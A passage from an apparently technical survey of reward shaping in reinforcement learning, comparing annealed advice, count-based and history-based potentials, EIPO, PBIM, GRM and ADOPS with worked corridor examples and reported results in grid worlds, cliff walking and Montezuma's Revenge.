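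On the 2 × 2 grid, agents using PIES learned the optimal policy even from the bad expert. With the good expert, they learned slightly faster than agents without advice. The researchers tried four values of C, the number of episodes during which the advice has influence, and reported the best one for each expert. These were 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice would need extra training runs to find a suitable value.

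PIES also sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, with C set to 100 and 200. Those tests used only good advice, so the evidence for recovery from bad advice comes from a four-cell grid. Bahrpeyma classifies PIES as guidance outside the reward that recovers the exact optimum in the limit. If training stops before ξ reaches zero, the advice may still determine what the agent does.

Phasing out a bonus also assumes that the learner can eventually do without it, but the bird that could not remember where it had looked for worms always needed it.

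### Multiplying a potential by a falling weight

A designer might expect annealing to be safe throughout if the bonus is potential-based. The obvious method is to multiply the whole bonus by the current weight:

F = w_k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The cancellation fails if the weight changes during an episode. Suppose the potentials in the corridor are 0.81 at S, 0.9 at C1, 1 at C2, and zero at the exit and G. These are the true values of walking to the goal from each cell, so they seem like ideal guidance. Suppose also that the weights on successive steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.

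| Move | Weight w_k | Weighted bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to C1 | 1 | 0 | −0.405 |
| C1 to C2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C2 to G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total on the way to G | – | 0 | −0.81 |
| S to the exit | 1 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The weighted bonus subtracts 0.81 from the agent's return if it leaves and nothing if it walks to the goal. If the exit pays 0.6, the optimal policy stays the same, because the goal is already the better choice. If the exit pays 0.9, leaving is optimal under the true reward, but its training return is only 0.09, compared with 0.81 for the goal. The bonus therefore makes walking to the goal optimal during training.

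The corrected bonus uses the new weight for the state the agent enters and the old weight for the state it leaves:

F = γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)

It treats w_kΦ as a potential that changes during training, so Devlin and Kudenko's rule applies. Both routes now lose 0.81, so leaving keeps its lead of 0.09.

The difference between the two formulas shows where the error comes from:

w_k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = [γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)] + γ(w_k − w_{k+1})Φ(s′)

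The last term is an extra bonus for entering states with high potential while the weight is falling. On the way to the goal, it is worth 0.405 at C1 and another 0.405, after discounting, at C2. The total equals the 0.81 loss that should have remained.

Slow schedules make this error small. If the potentials lie between 0 and 1 and the weight falls evenly over K steps, the extra bonuses in one episode add up to at most γ/[K(1 − γ)]. For K = 10,000, that is 0.0009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. A designer can eliminate the error by changing the weight only between episodes, since each episode then has an ordinary fixed potential. Any error ends when the weight reaches zero, but a learner that stops exploring while the weight is falling may keep the wrong choice.

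### Bonuses that shrink with experience

A schedule removes the bonus at the same rate whether or not the agent has discovered anything. A count-based bonus instead falls as the agent revisits a state. A common form is

bonus = β/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to s so far and β sets the size. Suppose only C1 has such a bonus, with β = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, any fixed bonus below 0.19 leaves the goal optimal, and this one falls below that level at the seventh entry. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.02, and the bonus takes 632 entries to fall below it.

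If every state has a bonus between 0 and b, the bonuses add between 0 and b/(1 − γ) to any policy's return, so the best policy for the training reward loses at most b/(1 − γ) of true return. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, going to the goal earns 0.21 more true return than the best alternative, so it is sure to be optimal for the training reward once all bonuses are below 0.021. With β = 0.5, the bonuses fall that low only after the agent has visited each cell 567 times.

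The bonus on C1 could disappear too soon to help. It draws the agent away from the exit only while it is above 0.114, which covers the first 19 entries into C1. For the ε-greedy agent that breaks ties at C1 by stepping back, each entry has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to G before the agent returns to C1, so the chance of finding the goal in 19 entries is below 5%. The agent uses up most of the bonus walking back and forth. A bonus on every cell works better here because C2 keeps a larger bonus than C1 as long as the agent visits C2 less often.

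The belief-based method of Marom and Rosman (2018) reduces the influence of the designer's guesses as evidence accumulates. Bahrpeyma describes it as adding prior beliefs to the reward distribution, with a proof that Q-learning still recovers the original optimal policy under suitable conditions. The standard Bayesian average is a simple illustration of this idea:

r̃ = (κr₀ + nr̄)/(κ + n)

Here r₀ is the reward the designer expects, κ is the number of observations that expectation is worth, and r̄ is the average of the n rewards the agent has observed. Suppose the designer expects a reward of 0.9 for the exit, with κ = 10. If the agent has exited n times and received 0.6 each time, the training reward is 0.6 + 3/(10 + n). After five exits it falls to 0.8, which is low enough to make the goal optimal again.

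A pessimistic belief may never get this correction. If the designer expects G to give a reward of only 0.5, G looks worth 0.405 from S, and an agent that always takes the better-looking option never goes there to learn the actual reward. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning rules out this case by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action.

### A potential that depends on the learner's history

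Counts and beliefs depend on everything the agent has experienced, while an ordinary potential depends only on its current state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend potentials to the learner's whole history, h_t, which contains every state, action and reward up to step t of training. Their bonus is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

One example of the potential φ is the number of different places the agent has ever visited. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) is a model whose state includes what the agent has learned so far. A policy in this model is a complete learning algorithm, since it determines how the agent acts after any possible experience.

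Lidayan and colleagues' first theorem concerns choosing the best learning algorithm for a range of possible environments. Over the learner's whole life, the bonuses add up to −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the starting history, so they do not change which algorithm earns the most true return on average. They also prove the converse, that any bonus without this form makes the wrong algorithm optimal in some setting. The best algorithm in this sense accounts for the return lost while exploring, so it may stop exploring before it finds the optimal policy for its environment.

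The researchers tested the theorem on a game with two levers that paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The learner, a neural network, had ten pulls to find and use the better lever. An outer training process improved the network, and only this process received the bonus. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. When the researchers used that number directly as a bonus, the outer process settled on learners that kept pulling the first lever to pay, even if it was the worse one. When they used it as a potential, the outer process found good learners sooner and could still reach the best strategy. The results are averages over ten runs.

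#### Near-optimality late in training

The second theorem concerns an ordinary learner that is looking for a good policy in one environment. Over an episode of N steps that starts at training step t, the bonuses add up to

γ^N φ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t)

The subtracted term is the same for every policy, but the other term is higher for a policy that raises φ during the episode. This bonus can therefore make exploring worthwhile at the expense of the true reward, which doesn't happen with an ordinary potential that is correctly set to zero at the end of the episode.

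Lidayan and colleagues limit this effect by requiring φ to have an upper bound and never to fall during training. Such a potential must converge, so for any tolerance δ, there is a point in training after which φ rises by less than δ in total. From then on, the bonus can raise the return of the learner's current policy by less than δ relative to any alternative. If that policy has the highest training return, its true return is within δ of the optimum. Bahrpeyma places this result in the third class, G3, because it gives an approximate optimum instead of the exact one.

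The theorem still requires the learner to find the policy with the highest training return. If an agent visits only S and the exit and then stops exploring, its potential also stops rising. But going to the goal would give it a higher training return, so its policy does not meet the theorem's condition.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Without this assumption the result can fail, as it does in the corridor. Let φ be 0.3 times the number of different cells the agent has visited, including the exit and G. Once the agent has visited all five, φ stays at 1.5 and every further step has a bonus of 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.15. Taking the exit requires one step and now returns 0.45, while reaching G requires three steps and returns 0.81 − 0.4065, or about 0.40. Taking the exit has become optimal even though φ is bounded and has stopped changing.

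Lidayan and colleagues correct this by adding to the agent's last step all the bonuses it would have received in the rest of a full-length episode. Grześ recommends setting ordinary potentials to zero at the end of an episode, but Lidayan and colleagues do not do this with φ, because what the agent learned in one episode can still be useful in the next.

#### Which exploration bonuses qualify

The number of different states visited meets the conditions in a finite environment, since it never falls and cannot exceed the number of states. It does not meet them in an environment with endlessly many new states, such as a television with infinitely many channels. Lidayan and colleagues include count-based rewards in their class, but this does not automatically cover the formula β/√n. Without discounting, its potential would be the running total of all bonuses, and 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … grows without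 limit. By the separate bound b/(1 − γ), the distortion still disappears if the agent keeps visiting every state.

They also include information gain, a bonus for becoming more certain about how the environment works. Without discounting, this bonus equals the change in a potential that measures certainty. A surprising observation can make an agent less certain for a while, so to ensure that the potential never falls, a designer could define it as the greatest certainty reached so far.

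Prediction error does not qualify, because it rises and falls with whatever the agent is looking at. It also causes the noisy TV problem, which Lidayan and colleagues reproduced in an eight-state world with a true reward of 1 in the last state. Near the start, the agent could watch a "television" that moved it at random between two states. However often it watched, its model predicted the next state correctly only half the time. When the bonus for these errors averaged 1 or more per step of watching, the agent reliably learned to keep watching and earned almost no true reward.

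The researchers then replaced this bonus with two potentials. An ordinary potential gave less familiar states higher values. A history potential rose with the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves. Watching the television could not keep raising that accuracy. Over 20 runs, the agent learned to reach the true reward sooner than it did without a bonus.

Bonuses for varied behaviour, called entropy bonuses, do not qualify either. In another experiment, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of levers tried, the agent tried more levers than one that relied on random actions alone, and it still learned to keep pulling the rewarded lever. When the agent instead received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the rewarded lever and others.

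The choice of potential also affected learning speed in mountain car, where the true reward was −1 per step until the car reached the top of the hill. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on that distance preserved the optimum but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. A history potential based on the greatest distance reached so far worked better, since rolling back did not lower it. Smoothing this maximum was meant to keep one lucky run from using up the incentive before the agent had learned to repeat that run.

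### Adjusting the weight by performance

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight of the bonus according to how much true return it costs. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained problem:

maximize J_train(π) subject to J_true(π) = max J_true(π′)

Only policies with the highest possible true return satisfy the constraint. Among these, the agent should choose the one with the highest training return. The bonus can therefore break ties between equally good policies without making a worse one optimal, and it does not have to disappear.

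Nobody knows the highest possible true return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the true reward for comparison. The mixed policy, π_mix, trains on

(1 + α) × true reward + intrinsic reward

and α changes according to the difference between the true returns of the two policies:

α ← α − β[J_true(π_mix) − J_true(π_true)]

Here π_true is the comparison policy, β is a step size, and α cannot be negative. When the mixed policy earns less true return than π_true, α rises and the bonus counts for less, and α falls when the mixed policy earns more, perhaps because exploration has led it to something new.

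In the corridor with the exit bonus of 0.3, going to the goal is optimal for the mixed policy when (1 + α) × 0.21 exceeds 0.3, or α is above about 0.43. Suppose α starts at zero, β is 0.5, and both policies reach their optimum before each adjustment. At first the mixed policy leaves and earns 0.6 while the comparison policy earns 0.81, so each adjustment raises α by 0.105. After five adjustments α is 0.525, and the mixed policy goes to the goal too. The two policies now earn the same, so α stops changing and the bonus remains in the training reward.

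This works only if the comparison policy finds the goal. If both policies have found only the exit, each earns 0.6 and α does not change. The original constraint rules out this result, but the algorithm can compare the mixed policy only with the best policy it has learned so far. EIPO also saves data by training one policy on the other's experience. This requires the two to stay similar, so the comparison policy does not search independently.

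Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with random network distillation, a bonus based on one neural network's error in predicting the output of a second, fixed network for the current state. The error usually falls as the state becomes familiar, so the bonus shrinks with repeated visits, like a count-based bonus. In a small navigation task, the true reward was at the top of the map, and objects that changed position every episode kept a corridor at the bottom looking new. The agent with a fixed bonus weight spent its time in the corridor and did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did best on average over five runs. Its α fell during the first half-million steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the true reward, and rose after about a million steps.

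They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that one method scores higher than another, so 0.5 means neither has an advantage.

| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| Fixed bonus weight against no bonus | 0.49 |
| EIPO against no bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO against a bonus that fades on a fixed schedule | 0.59 |

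The faded bonus also did better than the fixed one. In most games, α rose during training, which has a similar effect to annealing, but in some it fell. In Carnival, a late fall in α coincided with a jump in the score, and a schedule that only reduces the bonus could not have made that change.

Like EIPO, an existing method keeps two policies similar, but it lacks EIPO's constraint. Compared with an agent trained without a bonus, it did no better than a fixed bonus with the same reward scaling. This suggests that much of EIPO's gain comes from the constraint rather than from keeping the policies similar.

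EIPO's advantage is less clear in games where exploration is hard. Across the games in which a fixed bonus beat no bonus, such as Montezuma's Revenge, EIPO's average normalized score was 436, compared with 427 for a fixed bonus with the same reward scaling and 384 for the faded bonus. The confidence intervals were far wider than these differences, with EIPO's running from 109 to 875. EIPO's gains were also less consistent in preliminary tests with another bonus, based on the agent's errors in predicting what happens next. Chen and colleagues suggest that the designer may need to tune the starting value of α and its step size to suit the bonus.

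## Turning an arbitrary learned reward into one that keeps the optimum

Annealing removes a bonus and EIPO changes its weight, but neither changes the bonus itself. A designer who already has a useful bonus, such as random network distillation (RND) or a network trained by LIRPG, might prefer to keep it and modify it so that it preserves the optimal policy. The designer can rarely write down a potential for it, because the bonus may depend on everything the agent has seen and may change during training.

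One research group has proposed three ways to convert such a bonus without writing down a potential. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation subtracts the bonus at the end of the episode, and Generalized Reward Matching spreads the subtraction over time. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping changes the bonus only where it would make the agent prefer the wrong action. All three assume that the agent also receives the true reward. If a Eureka program replaces the true reward, the designer would first have to add the program's output to the true reward instead.

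### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). Let F_t be the original bonus at step t of an episode whose N steps run from 0 to N − 1. The converted bonus is

F′_t = F_t, on every step before the last

F′_{N−1} = −(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−2) F_{N−2}) / γ^(N−1), on the last step

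Dividing by γ^(N−1) compensates for discounting, so the final deduction, discounted back to the start, equals the total discounted bonus the agent has collected. With the bonus of 0.5 for entering C1, an agent that walks straight to the goal gains 0.5 on its first move and loses 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62, on its third. Its return is 0.81, as it would be without the bonus. The bonus of 0.3 on the exit has no effect because the agent receives it on the last step, and the formula leaves out that step's bonus.

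To see why the optimum survives, consider an agent partway through an episode. Whatever it collects from now on, it will repay in full. Its other debt is the repayment for earlier bonuses, which at step t comes to

−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(t−1) F_{t−1}) / γ^t

After one entry into C1, this is −0.56 however the agent finishes the episode, so it cannot affect which action is best.

PBIM is a potential-based bonus that can be used without knowing its potential. The potential at each step is minus the discounted sum of the bonuses still to come, so the difference between two successive potentials is the current bonus. The potential is not zero at the end of the episode, as Grześ's rule would require. But the earlier potentials also depend on what the agent does next, and the effect of this dependence cancels the effect of the nonzero final potential.

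The proof needs only one assumption about the bonus, that F_t does not depend on actions the agent takes later in the same episode. Otherwise the agent's current actions could change the bonuses from earlier steps. Visit counts, prediction errors and RND all meet this condition, as does any fixed function of the current state and action. Empowerment, which rewards states from which the agent's actions strongly influence what follows, fails it because its value depends partly on those future actions.

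The episode also has to end, because an agent that walks between S and C1 in the corridor forever never gives back any of its 2.63. A time limit fixes this, but the amount the agent gives back can be enormous. With a limit of 100 steps, it would lose about 89,000 on its last move, in an environment where no true reward exceeds 1.

Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so PBIM tends to give the agent many small gains and then one large loss. The agent may therefore learn to assign low values to states near the end of an episode, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalized version, which subtracts the recent average bonus from each F_t before converting it, so that the gains and the losses that offset them both average about zero.

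Normalization does not remove a further problem for a learner that keeps one value estimate per state and action. An agent that enters C1 once on its way to the goal loses 0.62 on the final move, and an agent that enters it twice loses 1.38. The learner averages the two in its single estimate for moving from C2 to G. The proof compares continuations of the same history, but this estimate mixes several histories. Extra wandering early in an episode can therefore lower the learner's estimate of moving to the goal, at least until it stops wandering.

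### Spreading the repayment over time

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus:

F′_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i

Here m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. These shares must meet two conditions:

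- *Full repayment*: for each step i, the shares m(t, i) add up to 1 over the rest of the episode.
- *No advance repayment*: m(t, i) = 0 whenever i is later than t.

If the original bonus also does not depend on later actions, the converted bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The researchers also prove the converse, that GRM can express every potential-based bonus that keeps the optimum.

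PBIM is the case in which all repayment falls on the last step. At the other extreme, the agent repays each bonus on the step that earns it, which is perfectly safe and leaves no bonus. Between them lies a family with a fixed delay of D steps. In the middle of an episode it gives

F′_t = F_t − F_{t−D}/γ^D

and on the last step the agent repays whatever is still outstanding. With D = 1, entering C1 earns 0.5 and the next move costs 0.56. An ordinary potential of 0.56 on C1 would produce exactly the same numbers.

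The delay affects learning but not the optimum. Forbes and colleagues argue that a long delay can help because the agent takes longer to discover that the bonuses cancel out overall, and explores in the meantime. A short delay keeps the offsetting deduction small and close to the bonus that caused it, but the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it finds the true reward.

### Results in a locked room and beside a cliff

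Forbes and colleagues tested these conversions in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth a reward of 1. The agent sees only part of the grid. Its bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times it has visited the same position, with or without the key, during the current episode.

This bonus can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay reaching the goal. Waiting one step near the goal reduces the return by about 1 − γ and adds at most α/2 if the agent is on a square for the first time. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the gain at most 0.0025, so waiting lowers the return. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the loss is about 0.005 and the gain can reach 0.0125, so waiting can raise it.

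| Training reward | Steps to goal, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Steps to goal, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | did not converge | – |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | did not converge | – |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
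| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |

In the setting that rewards dawdling, the agent with the plain bonus took 62 steps to reach the goal, while all four GRM agents took fewer than 40. GRM with a delay of ten steps worked well with or without normalization. PBIM did worse, as its normalized version quickly converged to a 51-step route and its unnormalized version was no better than having no bonus. Both PBIM versions provably have the same optimal policies as the true reward, but this did not determine how the agents behaved after 10 million steps.

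The D = 1 agents had a different problem. Neighbouring squares often have similar bonuses, so F_t − F_{t−1}/γ is usually slightly negative, and more negative where the bonus is high, which discourages the agent from staying in unfamiliar areas. In an intermediate setting, with α = 0.02, the D = 1 agent without normalization failed to converge. The researchers report variation across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be luck.

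The second test uses a task that needs no exploration bonus. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal worth 100, losing 1 for each ordinary move and 100 if it falls. The best route takes 13 moves and returns 88. The RND bonus is deliberately large and slow to fade, to test whether the conversions can protect a simple Q-learning agent from a distracting reward.

In the 2024 conference version, agents with the plain bonus or unnormalized PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with normalized PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus. In the later study's training schedule, random moves fell to 10% within 180 episodes instead of 2,250. This time even the agents with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal, though slowly and by a longer route. Over ten runs per method, only the agents without a bonus and the two kinds of D = 1 agent found the best route every time. The others,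 including all the PBIM agents, took slightly longer on average, and unnormalized GRM with D = 10 did worst.

A longer cliff, 50 squares wide, was meant to show a case where the bonus is needed. In the first study, agents with normalized PBIM earned significantly more reward than agents without a bonus, but no agent settled on a reliable route in 10,000 episodes. In the second, all the agents, including those without a bonus, came within about a step of the best route. The two studies list the same settings for this test, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Neither result shows that a converted bonus is needed to solve the task.

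### Correcting a bonus only where it would mislead

PBIM and GRM remove every lasting difference that the bonus makes between actions, which is more than policy invariance requires. A bonus of 0.1 on the exit raises the return from leaving, but walking to the goal remains optimal. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that some rewards keep the optimum even though no potential-based bonus of the kind GRM covers could produce them. The exit bonus is an example, because under GRM leaving and walking must have the same expected intrinsic return from S, and here leaving has 0.1 and walking has zero.

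This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which concerns bonuses that keep the optimal policy in every environment. A single environment allows more bonuses, but a designer needs to know the values of actions there to use them.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) gets those values from the learner. It needs two critics, the parts of a learner that estimate returns: one for true reward and one for intrinsic reward. Agents trained with RND commonly have both already. Let V_true and V_int be the estimated values of the current state under the agent's current policy, and Q_true and Q_int those of the action it is considering, where Q_int includes the original bonus F. ADOPS gives the agent F′ = F + C, with the correction

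C = min(0, V_true + V_int − Q_true − Q_int − ε), if Q_true < V_true

C = max(0, V_true + V_int − Q_true − Q_int), if Q_true ≥ V_true

Here ε is a very small positive number. If an action is worse than the current policy in true return but the bonus makes it look better overall, C lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse than the policy. If an action is at least as good in true return but the bonus makes it look worse, C raises the bonus until the two look equal. In all other cases C is zero.

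#### Why the rule keeps the optimum

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an idealized version of the rule, where the optimal values are known. The optimum stays the same if all truly optimal actions remain tied for the highest value after the bonus is added, and every other action stays below them. Forbes and colleagues build the rule from these two requirements. In this version, V_int is the most intrinsic reward the agent can collect while following a truly optimal policy.

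With the bonus of 0.3 on the exit, leaving has a true value of 0.6 and a combined value of 0.9, while walking to the goal has a value of 0.81. The rule subtracts just over 0.09 from the bonus, which puts leaving just below 0.81. With a bonus of 0.1, leaving has a combined value of only 0.7, so the rule leaves the bonus unchanged.

In practice, a learner has at best the values of its current policy. When the rule uses these values, the proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. Suppose the agent always takes the exit, but would go on to the goal if it ever reached C1. Its policy has a true value of 0.6 and an intrinsic value of 0.3. Walking has a higher true return but a combined value of only 0.81, so the rule adds 0.09 to it. Both actions now have a combined value of 0.9, so the adjusted reward favors neither.

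That tie ends once the agent sometimes walks. If it walks half the time, its policy is worth 0.705 in true return and 0.15 in original bonuses, a total of 0.855. The rule raises the value of walking to 0.855 and lowers the value of leaving to just below that. Always leaving is therefore not a stable policy, because the agent can improve by walking more often, until it always heads for the goal.

But walking leads by only ε, compared with 0.21 under the true reward. Wherever the correction is needed, it leaves the better action with a minimal lead, so an estimation error slightly larger than ε can reverse the order.

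### What the guarantee is worth early in training

Near the start of training, the errors are likely to be far larger than that. The agent that has learned only about the exit values leaving at 0.6 and walking to C1 at 0.486, since it expects to step back and leave. A bonus of 0.15 on C1 would raise the value of walking there to 0.636 and draw the agent towards the undiscovered goal. But according to the agent's current estimates, the bonus makes an inferior action attractive, so ADOPS cuts it to just under 0.114, and the agent goes on leaving at once.

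ADOPS weakened this harmless bonus because the true-reward critic had not learned that moving from C2 to G is worth 1, and the agent is now less likely to try the move and correct the estimate. ADOPS needs accurate estimates in the states the agent rarely visits, which are the ones an exploration bonus is supposed to lead it to.

Before the agent has found any true reward, small errors in the critic's estimates can determine which actions the bonus still encourages. The estimates of true value should all be the same at this point, but a neural network's estimates will rarely be exactly equal. An unfamiliar action with an above-average intrinsic value keeps its advantage if its estimated true value is at or above that of the current policy. If the estimate is even slightly lower, the rule removes nearly all of the advantage.

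Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's critics were much more accurate late in training than early on. They therefore also tested ADOPES, which introduces the correction gradually. In the corridor, such an agent could first follow the full bonus to the goal, and the rule would later have nothing to correct. But ADOPES does not protect the optimum while the correction is weak, and afterwards it does so only as far as the critics have learned the true values. If the critics never learn about a distant reward, the method preserves the agent's mistaken preferences.

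Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the features of current systems that can affect these guarantees. PBIM and GRM, for instance, rely on a bonus and the later deduction that offsets it having the same scale. If the training program rescales rewards during the episode, the two no longer cancel.

### The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge

The DoorKey and cliff tasks are small, and agents can solve some of them without any bonus. To compare the methods where exploration matters more, Forbes and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus. They converted it with each of their own methods. As an alternative, they tested PIES, which they describe as a shrinking weight on the added reward, although Behboudian and colleagues had kept the advice out of the reward.

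| Training reward | Runs | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RND bonus | 20 | Basis for comparison |
| PBIM, with and without normalization | 1 each | Always zero |
| GRM, normalized | 10 | Below the plain bonus (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, not normalized | 10 | Below the plain bonus (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Good at first, then fell and did not recover |
| ADOPS | 20 | Above the plain bonus on average |
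| ADOPES | 20 | Above the plain bonus (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Above the plain bonus on average |

PBIM failed because its repayment grew too large. The factor 1/γ^(N−1) grows exponentially with episode length. At γ = 0.99, it is about 23,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps and over 500 million for one of 2,000. Forbes and colleagues found that in this game's long episodes, the repayment saturated the agent's action probabilities, so the agent chose one action almost every time and stopped exploring. They ran each version only once, but further runs would probably have failed too, because the growth comes from the formula.

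GRM can avoid this explosion by keeping the delay short. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the amount GRM later subtracts is only about 11% larger than the original bonus. Yet neither version of GRM matched the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute ADOPS's advantage to the fact that it lets intrinsic return differ between actions, while PBIM and GRM eliminate those differences. Their results fit this explanation, but ADOPS and GRM also differ in other ways, such as their use of the critics' estimates.

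The researchers set PIES to reduce the bonus's weight to zero halfway through training, at which point the method starts preserving the optimal policy. Its return dropped sharply as the weight approached zero. The agents had not learned enough to manage without the bonus. A slower schedule might have delayed the drop, but it would also have delayed the guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved.

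All three versions of ADOPS did significantly better than PIES (p < 0.0001). The evidence that they improve on the plain bonus is much weaker. Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES, the version that phases the correction in. Its p-value of 0.038 would not pass a standard adjustment for testing three versions, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

PIES had done well early on, apparently because its falling weight passed through a better value for the bonus, so the researchers included the half-strength version. The plain RND bonus might therefore also have improved at a lower weight, which further complicates the comparison.

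The scores also don't show whether the conversion kept the optimal policy, because the researchers had no optimal policy for the game to compare the results with. The experiment does suggest that ADOPS can correct a bonus without losing its benefit for exploration, but only for one bonus in one game.

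## How much learning speed is lost by allowing only potentials

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned less from bonuses converted by GRM than from the original bonus. GRM takes an existing bonus and later subtracts what the agent received, but a designer can also write a potential from scratch. With the right potential, an agent can learn its task almost at once.

### The best possible potential

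The natural candidate for Φ is V\*, the optimal value function of the true reward. In the corridor, this potential is 0.81 at S, 0.9 at C1, 1 at C2, and zero at the exit and G.

| Move | True reward | Bonus | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: take the exit | 0.6 | −0.81 | −0.21 |
| S: walk to C1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C1: step back to S | 0 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| C1: go on to C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2: step back to C1 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
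| C2: go on to G | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With V\* as the potential, every correct move has a reward of 0, and every wrong move has an immediate penalty equal to the resulting loss in true return, so an agent can choose correctly by comparing only the next reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) proves in general that, with this potential, the gap in total reward between the optimal action and any other is the same whether the agent counts rewards over one step, ten steps or forever, provided it acts optimally afterwards.

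Suppose the agent that has learned only about the exit now trains on these rewards, with a step size of 1 and no random moves. It takes the exit once more, and its estimate for leaving drops from 0.6 to −0.21. In the next episode it walks back and forth while its other outdated estimates fall, and it reaches G on the 15th move. Without the potential, it reached G in one episode in 7,240.

Devidze measured the effect in a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms, with a single reward at the goal. A Q-learning agent trained on the true reward needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the best return, compared with 15 with V\* as the potential. These are averages over 40 runs.

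However, a designer who knows V\* and how the environment works can already compute the optimal actions, so the agent has nothing left to discover. The loss of speed from allowing only potentials must come from the difficulty of finding a good potential and representing it accurately enough when the designer has not solved the task, and from useful effects that no potential can produce.

### A potential as a set of starting estimates

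Wiewiora proved in 2003 that training with a fixed potential is equivalent to training on the true reward with different initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko describe the equivalent learner, which adds each state's potential to the initial Q-values of all its actions and then learns from the true reward alone.

To see why, compare two Q-learning agents that make the same moves. The first receives the potential-based bonus and has estimates Q(s, a). The second receives no bonus, and its estimates start out higher by Φ(s). After a move from s to s′ with true reward r, the first agent's error is

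r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second agent's error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′ and can move outside the maximum. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank their actions in the same order. If they choose actions by comparing estimates, as an ε-greedy agent does, they continue to behave identically.

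The argument holds only if each state-action pair has its own estimate, the potential is fixed and depends only on the state, and the potential is zero where episodes end. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, although policy invariance still holds. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, because the designer can't set each starting estimate separately.

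Starting estimates lose their influence as the agent learns. With a step size of 0.1, the starting value's direct weight in an estimate falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, after 50 updates. A potential can encourage exploration early on, but under the usual conditions for convergence it cannot produce the permanent exploration needed by the bird that could not remember where it had looked for worms.

### Potentials in a planner with limited depth

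A potential affects an agent that plans d steps ahead differently, by changing only how it values the state s_d where each plan stops. The bonuses cancel along the plan as before, leaving γ^d Φ(s_d) and a constant. Chess programs similarly score the position they have reached when they stop searching. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares this approach with reward design. A general reward can reproduce any such scores for final states, and it can also change the rewards earlier in the plan.

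Scoring final states would be enough for the bird that saw the worm but could not plan far enough ahead. Once the bird had learned how its moves work, a potential equal to V\* would lead it straight to the worm at any planning depth of one step or more. However, the designer would have to supply a value for every combination of bird and worm positions, whereas the recency bonus needed only two weights.

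It would not help the bird with the wrong model, so the extra freedom of a general reward is most useful when a planner has faults besides limited depth.

### Why a good potential can still fail

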